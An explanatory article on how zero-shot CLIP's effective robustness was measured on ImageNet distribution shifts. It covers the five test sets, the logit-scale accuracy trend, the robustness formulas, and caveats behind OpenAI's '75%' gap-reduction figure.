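# Zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet distribution shifts

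## Before CLIP: how ImageNet classifiers were tested on different images

CLIP is an image-recognition model that OpenAI trained on pictures from the web and their accompanying text, and released in 2021. It can sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a widely used benchmark, without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures. Researchers call this zero-shot use. OpenAI reported that when the test pictures changed, for instance from photographs to sketches, zero-shot CLIP kept far more of its accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same score on the original test. The usual measure of this advantage is effective robustness, the number of percentage points by which a model's accuracy on the changed pictures exceeds the accuracy predicted from its original ImageNet score.

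Effective robustness and the test sets used to measure it predate CLIP by a year or two. Researchers developed them out of concern that a good ImageNet score was a poor guide to how a classifier would do on other images.

The ImageNet task, as set by a yearly competition in 2012, has 1,000 classes. A model trains on about 1.28 million labelled photographs, then has to name the class of each of 50,000 validation photographs that it has not trained on. Its reference accuracy is its top-1 accuracy on this validation set, meaning the share of photographs for which its highest-scoring class is correct. (Top-5 accuracy counts a photograph as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring.) AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition, has a reference accuracy of about 56.5%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that became the default baseline, reaches about 76%, and the best models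 of 2020 reach about 88%.

ImageNet's training and validation photographs came from the same collection process, so validation accuracy measures performance on more pictures of the same kind. For a long time, researchers who wanted a harder test digitally added noise, blur or artificial fog to validation photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls these synthetic shifts and distinguishes them from natural distribution shifts, which use only unmodified images that differ from ImageNet in how they were collected or what they depict. Most of the evidence about CLIP's robustness comes from five test sets of the natural kind.

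### Five test sets

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Very little by design: new photographs from a repeat of the original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Renditions such as paintings, cartoons, toys and sculptures |
| ImageNet-Sketch | just over 50,000 | 1,000 | Sketches |
| ObjectNet | about 50,000 | 113 of its 313 | Backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
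| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |

ImageNetV2 was originally meant to have no distribution shift from ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it as a second validation set to test whether years of tuning against the first had inflated classifiers' scores. They collected pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals, and showed them in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers selected the images that showed a given class and, as in the original instructions, left out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some original validation images, so the team could match the selection frequencies of the new set to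 those of the old one. They then drew ten images per class.

Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-152, for example, went from 78.3% to 67.0%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point either way, so chance can't explain the drop, but the details of how the images were selected can. When Recht and colleagues drew from the same pool but required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original, and when they took the most frequently selected images, it was 2.1 points above. All three versions have correct labels. In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for statistical bias in the matching would shrink the drop to about 3.6 points. So ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the five shifts, and the shift has no simple description.

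ImageNet-R differs obviously from ImageNet because it consists of renditions of objects, which the ImageNet instructions had excluded. To build it for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) searched mainly Flickr for class names combined with words like "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Mechanical Turk workers discarded the false hits, and graduate students checked the remaining images. The dataset covers only 200 classes, partly because renditions of some objects, such as strawberries, are easier to find than renditions of others, such as radiators, and partly because some classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, are too hard to tell apart as cartoons. A ResNet-50 scores 92.1% on the ordinary validation photographs of those 200 classes and 36.1% on the renditions, a robustness gap of 56 points.

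Both scores in the comparison use the same 200 classes. Choosing among 200 labels is easier than choosing among 1,000, so comparing a 200-class score with a full ImageNet score would understate the gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still uses this 200-class baseline and restricts the models' predictions to those classes.

ImageNet-Sketch is a year older than ImageNet-R. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced a training method that discourages a network from relying on local colour and texture. To test it, they needed pictures in which colour and texture would be of little use, so they searched the web for sketches of each class and assembled a set that matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*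 (2024) counts over 50,000 sketches and describes the set's content as close to a subset of ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, excluding mirrored duplicates, all-black images and a "pirate ship" class that was collected incorrectly. Good results on both sets are therefore not fully independent evidence.

*ObjectNet*, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, borrowed the idea of a control from experimental science. Its photographs were taken for the dataset with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a classifier cannot rely on having learnt that a certain object usually stands upright on a certain surface. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) notes that the images were crowd-sourced, and the *ObjectNet* entry in Codesota, an online directory of benchmarks, lists roughly 50,000 images in 313 classes. About 113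 of these classes overlap with ImageNet, and only those are used to test ImageNet classifiers. The abstract of *ObjectNet* reports a 40 to 45% drop in performance relative to other benchmarks.

ObjectNet has its own biases. Borji, in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020), points out that it consists of indoor objects that many people own and can move, which leaves out animals and most things found outdoors. Borji also questioned some of the labels, but according to Taori and colleagues, a substantial drop in accuracy remains after accounting for this.

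### ImageNet-A and the filter behind it

ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) selected its images based on the errors of one kind of network, ResNet-50. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, they downloaded large numbers of user-labelled photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran ten crops of each through two ResNet-50s. They discarded an image if any crop was classified correctly or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited the shortlist to 15 examples of any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and people picked clear images with one object class each.

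For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452. The team kept 80 of those for the final set, about one in a thousand of the original photographs. The pictures are still recognisable, and the team estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%.

A new ResNet-50 that the same team trained from scratch, and did not use for filtering, scored 2.17%. This score is a poor measure of how ResNet-50 would do on hard photographs in general, because the filtering removed the ones it could handle. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to show that the failures carry over to other networks, and they largely do. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design, also gets about 2%. But the effect weakens as networks differ more from the one used for filtering. A deeper ResNet-152 reaches 6.1%, a ResNet-152 with redesigned blocks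 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a transformer that uses no convolutions, 28.2%. All of these networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet. Some of the improvement surely comes from better vision and some from simply being different from ResNet-50, but the scores alone don't separate the two.

The same effect appears when many models are plotted together. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found a bend, or "knee", at the reference accuracy of a ResNet-50. Models below that point score near chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above it, each extra percentage point on ImageNet goes with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. A single line can't describe this, so they fitted two that meet at the knee. A large lead over ResNet-50-like models on ImageNet-A, including CLIP's, is therefore partly an effect of the filter.

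### The accuracy trend

On the other four sets something more regular happens, and Recht and colleagues saw it first, on ImageNetV2. Although every model lost accuracy, the ranking of models hardly changed. The new score followed from the old one by a simple formula, in percentages:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

For the ResNet-152 above, the formula gives 66.7%, and the measured accuracy is 67.0%. The slope also resolves much of the original question. If newer models had improved by overfitting the old validation set, each point gained there would have brought less than a point on the new set, but it brought slightly more.

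A straight line in raw percentages can't hold everywhere, though, because accuracy stops at 0 and 100. The strain is visible at the bottom of the range: for a Fisher-vector classifier, a method from before the neural-network era with a reference accuracy of 35.1%, the formula predicts 18.8%, and the measured figure is 24.1%. The remedy is to stretch the scale near its ends before fitting. One such stretch is the logit,

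$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which turns 50% into 0, 90% into about 2.2 and 99% into about 4.6. Its inverse is called expit. Another is the probit, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function Φ, which has nearly the same shape. On either scale the points fall much closer to a line.

Why there should be a line at all is less clear. Recht and colleagues offer a toy model, with the warning that it is not meant as the true explanation. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a single skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ). If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy works out as

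$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is then a linear function of skill, s. Eliminating s makes one accuracy a linear function of the other, with a slope that depends on the two spreads and an offset that depends on how much harder the new images are. This assumes that one number describes each classifier. In this framework, one number isn't enough for a model that lies well off the line, because the images that are hard for other classifiers are not hard for it to the same degree.

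Taori and colleagues followed up this observation with a survey of 204 models under 213 test conditions, with about a billion individual predictions in all. They list 78 standard models, trained on the ImageNet training set without special attention to robustness; 86 models with a robustness intervention; and 30 trained on substantially more data. (These counts add up to 194, ten short of the stated total.) They kept to natural shifts whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would have no substantial gap in accuracy between the test sets. They also cite evidence that humans do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

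For the standard models, a line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNetV2, both logit-scaled, fits almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. The r² is 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch follow the same broad pattern. Surprisingly, a better architecture raised a model's accuracy on both ImageNet and the other test sets but hardly ever moved it off the line.

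### Effective and relative robustness

Once there is a trend, one can ask how far a given model is from it. Write acc_ref(f) for the reference accuracy of a model f and acc_shift(f) for its shifted accuracy, meaning its top-1 accuracy on the changed test set. The accuracy trend is a function β that takes a reference accuracy and returns the shifted accuracy one would expect:

$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\left(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b\right)$$

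Here w and b are the slope and offset of the line on the logit scale. Taori and colleagues estimate them separately for each shifted test set, from the standard models only; a model with a robustness intervention or extra data has no influence on the line. Effective robustness is what remains after subtracting the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(f))$$

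Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fit gives w = 1 and b = −0.6. A model with a reference accuracy of 76.2% has a logit of about 1.164. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.564, which converts back to an expected shifted accuracy of about 63.7%. If the model scores 70% on the shifted images, its effective robustness is about 6.3 points. To have no robustness gap, it would need to score 76.2% on them, which would be an effective robustness of about 12.5 points.

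The same line predicts 35.4% for a model at 50% and 83.2% for a model at 90%. The expected gap therefore narrows from 14.6 to 6.8 points as models improve, even if they stay on the line and their effective robustness doesn't change. This makes the size of the gap alone a bad measure of robustness. A point of effective robustness is also harder to gain near the top of the scale, because the predicted accuracy is closer to 100%.

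Shifted accuracy alone is misleading in a different way. Taori and colleagues imagine one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points while the first lost five. On the invented line above, effective robustness would be +6.3 points for the first model and −7.2 for the second.

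Someone who simply wants the fewest errors on the shifted images should still take the second model, however. Effective robustness can even go up when a change to a model makes it worse on both tests, as long as the fall in shifted accuracy is smaller than the trend predicts. For this reason the same paper adds relative robustness. If f′ is the model f after some intervention, then

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f),$$

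which is the plain gain in shifted accuracy, whether or not reference accuracy rose too. A useful intervention should make both quantities positive.

Effective robustness is only as reliable as the line used to calculate it, and that line is a valid baseline only if ImageNet is a fair reference test for every model compared. In 2020, nearly every model in the plots had been trained on ImageNet, so few people had reason to question this assumption. Researchers later disputed whether it holds for models trained on other data.

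### What moved models off the line before 2021

Very little raised models above the trend. On ImageNetV2, a plain ResNet-50 lies 0.77 points below it, which gives an idea of the ordinary scatter. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each picture, lies 0.53 points below. With DeepAugment added, which makes distorted training pictures by altering the internals of an image-processing network, it lies 0.08 points below. Both methods had done well on synthetic corruptions. Across the non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24). Resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to fool a network, did not correlate with it at all (r = −0.05).

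Training a model to handle one kind of image change can barely help it with another. One of their models, trained on pictures with altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point of accuracy when a test altered saturation, while a baseline lost 12. On neighbouring frames of real video, it lost 18 points and the baseline lost 19.

When the test used the worst frame in a short stretch of video, adversarially trained models, which are trained on images altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 variants among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than the trend predicts for models as weak as they were, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more of the difficult frames correctly.

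More training data was the main exception, but it didn't help consistently. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks first trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 above. A very large network trained on Google's internal collection of 300 million images was 1.1 above, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same collection was 0.23 below, and some models trained on the full 21,000-class ImageNet were lower still. The Instagram gains are small but similar across several models, so they probably aren't noise. Even in the best case, though, the extra data only reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

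Models trained on extra data reached much higher effective robustness on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points, though some were again close to zero or below it. Taori and colleagues caution that a large collection of social-media pictures may well contain paintings and cartoons, which would make the test images less unfamiliar to a model trained on it. They asked the makers of the Instagram models how many such images the data contained but had received no answer by the time of writing.

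Researchers also disagreed openly about whether results on ImageNet-R showed that robustness interventions help on natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues, who made the dataset, reported that DeepAugment combined with AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on it from 36.1% to 46.8%, while extra pretraining on the 21,000-class ImageNet raised it by about a point. They took this as clear evidence that such interventions can help. Taori's team added the new models to their testbed and confirmed the effect, finding 10.2 points of effective robustness for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network, but they found none for the same models on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

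The two results are more compatible than the papers' tone suggests. Augmentation that scrambles texture helps when the shift is a change of texture, but there is no particular reason to expect it to help with a change of viewpoint, such as a teapot seen from below. The ImageNet-R paper concludes that no method it tested improved robustness consistently. In 2020, no model was yet well above the line on many shifts at once.

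Training on more data sometimes improves effective robustness, so Taori and colleagues tested whether training on less reduces it. They cut the ImageNet training set to a half, a quarter and so on down to one thirty-second, and separately cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125. Accuracy fell each time, but the models stayed on the same trend line, so their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. The number of images therefore doesn't explain why some models rise above the trend, at least for random subsets of ImageNet up to its full size. The experiment leaves open the effect of far larger training sets and the effect of different kinds of data, which became an interesting question with CLIP.

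### How widely the trend holds

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models on a range of problems beyond ImageNet and found similar lines in many of them. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, and several replications of it. They also used satellite images from later years and different regions, wildlife photographs from camera traps in new places, and a task of estimating the pose of household objects. On the probit scale, R² between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on one replication was 0.997 across 1,060 models, and it was 0.984 for the satellite images. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods that don't use deep learning fell on the same line as the neural networks.

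In a repeat of the subsampling experiment, CIFAR-10 models trained on 1% to 80% of the training set stayed on the line. So did networks tested after each pass through the training data. Model size, regularisation and optimiser did not affect the fit either.

The trend has exceptions. In Camelyon17, models classify whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the shifted test uses slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. On CIFAR-10 with plain Gaussian noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to reverse the correlation, so that models with better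 ordinary accuracy do worse under the shift. Researchers therefore need to check the trend on each test set before computing effective robustness from it, and ImageNetV2 easily passes this check.

Miller and colleagues also analyze a simple theoretical model that is relevant to models like CLIP. In it, a linear classifier separates two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, where d is large. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the clouds in a random direction. The probit-scaled accuracies before and after the shift then lie close to a line of slope α/γ, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The proof requires the classifier to be independent of the random direction. A classifier trained only on the original data satisfies this condition. A classifier pretrained on other data may not, because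 those data can contain information about the direction of the shift, and the classifier can then end up above the line.

Their experiments with pretrained models gave mixed results, consistent with this. Networks trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images fell on the usual line, at higher accuracies, but those trained on the wildlife photographs after ImageNet followed a different line. When the team tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without any CIFAR-10 training, the results formed another line, closer to equal accuracy on the original test and its replication.

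## The 2021 result: zero-shot CLIP above the ImageNet trend

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scored far above the accuracy trend on several shifted test sets. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training CLIP on images and text from the web and testing it zero-shot on ImageNet's validation photographs. The best version classified 76.2% correctly, about the same as a ResNet-50. A 2016 project by Ang Li and colleagues, which OpenAI's announcement page, *CLIP*, cites as the main inspiration for the model, had reached only 11.5% zero-shot.

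Zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 76.2% also made comparison easy, because ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same accuracy already existed. If CLIP beats one of them on sketches, higher ImageNet accuracy can't be the reason.

### Training on images and their text

CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, so that an image and its text would have similar embeddings.

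Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each image in the batch, the model has to work out which of the 32,768 texts belongs to it. Write u_i for the embedding of image i and v_j for the embedding of text j, both scaled to length 1. Their product u_i · v_j is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The model's probability that text j belongs to image i is

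$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, u_i \cdot v_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\lambda\, u_i \cdot v_k)}$$

where N is the batch size and λ is a multiplier that the model also learns, up to a maximum of 100. Training pushes up p_ii, the probability of the right text, and does the same in the other direction, from each text to its image. With λ at 100, small differences count for a lot: a text whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's comes out about 148 times as probable.

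Researchers call this training contrastive because the model only has to distinguish the right text from wrong ones, not write a caption. OpenAI first tried a network that predicted the text itself, but the contrastive version learned zero-shot ImageNet classification four to ten times as efficiently. Replacing the ResNet image encoder with a vision transformer made training another three times as efficient. Each model still went through the 400 million pairs 32 times, which would take 405 years at one image per second.

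This procedure doesn't refer to ImageNet's list of classes. "Zero-shot" means that nobody fitted the classifier to labelled examples from the dataset under test. It doesn't mean that the model was never trained on pictures of the objects, since the web certainly has pictures of bananas with the word "banana" next to them.

### From class names to a classifier

Once trained, CLIP can score how well any text fits any image. To make a classifier for ImageNet, one gives it a text for each class:

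1. Insert each of the 1,000 class names into a set of sentence templates, such as "a photo of a …".
2. Run every sentence through the text encoder and scale each embedding to length 1.
3. For each class, average the embeddings of its sentences and scale the result to length 1 again, which leaves one vector per class.
4. Run the test image through the image encoder, compute the cosine similarity between its embedding and each class vector, and answer with the class that scores highest.

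In symbols, let f(x) be the embedding of image x and g(s) the embedding of sentence s, both of length 1, and let t_1 to t_m be the templates. The vector for class c and the predicted class are

$$w_c = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(t_j(c))}{\left\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{m} g(t_j(c)) \right\rVert}, \qquad \hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \; f(x) \cdot w_c .$$

If a drawing of a banana has a similarity of 0.27 with the "banana" vector, 0.22 with "cucumber" and 0.19 with "slug", CLIP's prediction is "banana". The multiplier λ doesn't affect this prediction because it changes the probabilities but not their order.

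The first three steps happen only once. After that, zero-shot CLIP has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, which also multiplies the image features by one vector of weights per class. Zero-shot CLIP gets those weights from text rather than from labelled photographs, as a ResNet does, so anyone can change the list of classes by typing in new names, without retraining.

The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous (ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane"), and the text that accompanies web images is rarely a single word. OpenAI used 80 templates for ImageNet, and averaging over them raised accuracy by 3.5 points over a single standard template. The 80 include "a sketch of a …", "a tattoo of a …" and "a sculpture of a …", so the vector for "banana" is partly based on descriptions of drawn and sculpted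 bananas. This may help somewhat on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but CLIP's leads on those sets are many times larger than 3.5 points.

### The comparison on seven test sets

Radford and colleagues compared robustness on seven natural distribution shifts: the five test sets described above and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid (1,109 images) and Youtube-BB (2,530 images). Each video set has two scores, which they averaged. The first, pm-0, is ordinary accuracy on one selected frame per clip. The second, pm-10, is the share of clips for which the model is right on that frame and on all the similar-looking frames around it (up to 20).

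The CLIP comparison uses the general method of Taori and colleagues' 2020 survey but a different list of shifts. The survey covered ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch only in an appendix, and for video it compared worst-frame accuracy with accuracy on the selected frames. The CLIP comparison uses ImageNet accuracy as the reference for every shift. An average over CLIP's seven datasets therefore can't be compared with an average over the survey's seven.

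The main plot shows each model as one point, with its average accuracy on the seven shifted sets on the vertical axis and its average accuracy on ImageNet, computed separately for the classes in each set, on the horizontal axis. Radford and colleagues fitted lines to these averages on the logit scale, as in the 2020 survey, and estimated the uncertainty of the fits by resampling. A ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on the shifted images as on the corresponding ImageNet photographs.

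All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet-trained ones. The nine CLIP models have ImageNet accuracies from 59.6% to 76.2%. Five use a ResNet image encoder and four use a vision transformer, so the advantage doesn't depend on a transformer or a particular ImageNet score. According to Radford and colleagues, the models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift by "up to 75%". OpenAI put this figure near the top of its announcement.

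### CLIP against a ResNet-101

Radford and colleagues also compared the best CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy. The CLIP model is a large vision transformer that divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. OpenAI trained it for one extra pass at a higher resolution, on images 336 pixels wide.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | CLIP's lead (points) |
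|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

(The paper's appendix has 77.2% for CLIP on ImageNet-A, presumably because of rounding.)

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch are the easiest rows to interpret because both sets cover all 1,000 classes, so accuracy on each can be subtracted directly from the 76.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet-101 loses 11.9 points and CLIP loses 6.1, about half as much. On ImageNet-Sketch, the ResNet-101 loses 51.0 points and CLIP loses 16.0, which is 69% less.

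CLIP's lead on ImageNetV2 is by far its smallest, but it was large for the time. Taori and colleagues list a ResNet-101 with a reference accuracy of 76.2%, which lies 0.08 points above the ImageNetV2 trend. If this is the network CLIP was compared with, as seems likely, CLIP's lead of 5.8 points is almost identical to its effective robustness. Before CLIP, even the largest gains from extra training data were only about 2 points on this set.

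Nearly all of CLIP's advantage comes from datasets other than ImageNetV2. Its leads on the five datasets add up to 206 points, of which ImageNet-A supplies 36%, ImageNet-R 25%, ObjectNet 19%, ImageNet-Sketch 17% and ImageNetV2 3%. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both test whether a model can recognise renditions, and they share some images, so about two-fifths of the total reflects one ability. CLIP's lead is small when the new pictures are photographs chosen in the same way as ImageNet's, and very large when they are drawings or objects photographed from odd angles. Radford and colleagues thought the ImageNet-R result probably reflected a significant amount of creative content in CLIP's training data.

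### Why the table doesn't give 75%

Averaging the table is a crude way to check the headline figure. The ResNet-101 averages 32.5% on the five shifted sets and CLIP averages 73.7%. Subtracting both from 76.2% leaves gaps of 43.7 and 2.5 points, which would be a reduction of 94%.

The table omits the two video sets, but adding them makes the discrepancy worse. CLIP averages 92.3% on ImageNet-Vid and 91.9% on Youtube-BB, which brings its average over all seven sets to 79.0%. This is higher than its ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%, so the gap would be negative.

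It is a mistake to use 76.2% as the reference for every set. That figure comes from choosing among 1,000 classes, while five of the seven sets have far fewer, which makes the task easier (the video sets have 30 and 24 broad categories). If CLIP matched the ResNet-50's 92.1% on ordinary photographs of the ImageNet-R classes, its 88.9% on renditions would be a loss of about three points rather than a gain of almost 13.

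Radford and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the relevant classes for each reference score. For a model f, the average gap is

$$G(f) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ref},i}(f) - \text{acc}_{\text{shift},i}(f)\right),$$

where acc_shift,i is accuracy on shifted set i and acc_ref,i is accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the classes in that set. The 75% is then a reduction in G compared with an ordinary model at a similar level of reference accuracy.

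Suppose that an ordinary model, like the ResNet-101, makes "five times as many mistakes" under the shift, with error rates of 11% on the relevant ImageNet photographs and 55% on the shifted ones. Its gap is 44 points. Cutting this by 75% leaves a gap of 11 points, or 22% errors on the shifted images. So at its best, zero-shot CLIP makes roughly twice as many mistakes under the shift. That is a large improvement, but the table seems to suggest an even larger one, with the gap almost disappearing.

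### The contrast on ImageNet-A

The largest gap in the table, 2.7% against 77.1% on ImageNet-A, is also the least fair comparison, because ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The ResNet-101, which scored 2.7%, is a deeper network of the same design and shares most of the ResNet-50's mistakes. CLIP's best model has a different architecture and different training data, so it would probably have had an advantage on this dataset even if it were no better at recognising objects in general.

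The contrast is even starker because the comparison uses a model with 76.2% ImageNet accuracy, almost exactly at the bend in the ImageNet-A trend, where ordinary models' accuracy starts to rise steeply. If CLIP had scored a few points higher on ImageNet, an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have done far better on ImageNet-A, and CLIP's lead would have been much smaller. The bend also affects the seven-set average somewhat, since ImageNet-A makes up a seventh of the average and Radford and colleagues fitted that average with straight lines.

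The 2.7% score understates how well ImageNet-trained networks can do on ImageNet-A. EfficientNet-L2, a very large Google network that also learnt from 300 million other pictures, gets 84.9%, which is better than CLIP. Its reference accuracy is 88.3%, so this doesn't show that its effective robustness is as high as CLIP's.

None of this makes CLIP's 77.1% on ImageNet-A a bad result. The overall finding also holds without that dataset, though CLIP's average lead over the ResNet-101 falls from 41 points to 33.

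### Matching one list of classes to another

An ImageNet classifier always chooses among the same 1,000 classes, so testing it on a dataset with other classes requires some translation. For ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues simply ignored the model's scores for any class that the test set lacks. The video sets are harder to deal with because their categories are broader than ImageNet's. "Dog", for example, covers many separate ImageNet breeds. The 2020 survey gave each broad category K the highest score among the ImageNet classes that belong to it:

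$$s_K = \max_{c \in K} s_c$$

This works well enough for dogs, since a picture of a dog should get a high score for some breed, but it works badly for people because ImageNet has hardly any classes for them. The score for "person" in Youtube-BB is the highest of the scores for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, so a model could recognise a woman at a desk and still have no suitable class to put her in.

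CLIP doesn't need the translation, because it can use "person" as a class name. To test how much this helps, Radford and colleagues first ran CLIP with ImageNet's class names and the same pooling as for the other models, then built a new zero-shot classifier for each dataset from that dataset's own class names. Average effective robustness rose by about 5 points, with more than 70% of the improvement coming from Youtube-BB. Accuracy went up by 26.9 points on Youtube-BB, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid and 2.3 on ObjectNet, and didn't change on the other four datasets.

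The gain on ObjectNet is the surprising one, because Barbu and colleagues chose many of its classes to overlap with ImageNet's. Their names for the objects apparently suit CLIP slightly better than ImageNet's do. The 72.3% in the table above includes this gain. Judging by the paper's other figures, CLIP gets about 70.0% with ImageNet's names, which would reduce its lead over the ResNet-101 only slightly, from 39.7 points to 37.4.

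The choice of class names matters much more on video. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP beat the best earlier results on five of the seven sets: ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and both video sets. On Youtube-BB it scored 91.9%, against 65.6% for EfficientNet-L2, but without the 26.9 points that came from better names it scores about 65%, roughly the same as the older network. On ImageNet-Vid the same change lowers CLIP from 92.3% to about 84%, just below EfficientNet-L2's 85.1%. Both video records are therefore due to the class names. CLIP keeps the other three records with ImageNet's names, though on ImageNet-Sketch it leads by only 60.2% to 59.1%, over a network first trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

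Whether to count the gain from class names as robustness is partly a matter of definition. Both runs use the same images and image encoder, so the extra points come from removing a mismatch between two lists of labels and are weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar images. Still, a model that accepts the label "person" is plainly more useful for finding people in video than one that has to rely on "bridegroom" and "scuba diver". The gain is also large enough to affect the main result. In the example above, a 75% reduction left a gap of 11 points, and 5 points would be nearly half of that.

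### How far the tests were really unseen

Zero-shot CLIP's weights never depended on ImageNet's training labels, but Radford and colleagues write that they "repeatedly queried performance on full validation sets" to guide its development. They add that these sets often have thousands of examples, which is unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting. Their slides presenting the paper at ICML 2021 list the use of large validation sets for prompt engineering among CLIP's limitations. OpenAI also says that CLIP's zero-shot classifiers can be sensitive to phrasing and sometimes need trial and error. Someone with a new task and no labelled images could not know which phrasing worked best.

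The choice of prompt templates could have raised or lowered CLIP's measured effective robustness. Choosing templates that did well on ImageNet's own validation set would have raised CLIP's accuracy there, and therefore the accuracy that the trend predicts on the shifted sets. Effective robustness would then have fallen unless CLIP's actual accuracy on those sets rose by as much. Choosing templates that did well on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet would have increased it. Either effect is probably small, because picking sentences from a list leaves far less room for overfitting than training on a million labelled photographs. It could hardly produce a 35-point lead on sketches, although it is harder to rule out that it contributed a point or so of the 5.8-point lead on ImageNetV2.

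The choice of datasets raises a similar concern about CLIP's broader results. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the 27 datasets in their main evaluation were a somewhat haphazard collection that had evolved alongside CLIP. This is less of a concern for the robustness comparison, because other research groups had created all seven shifted datasets and published them with results for ordinary classifiers before CLIP came out.

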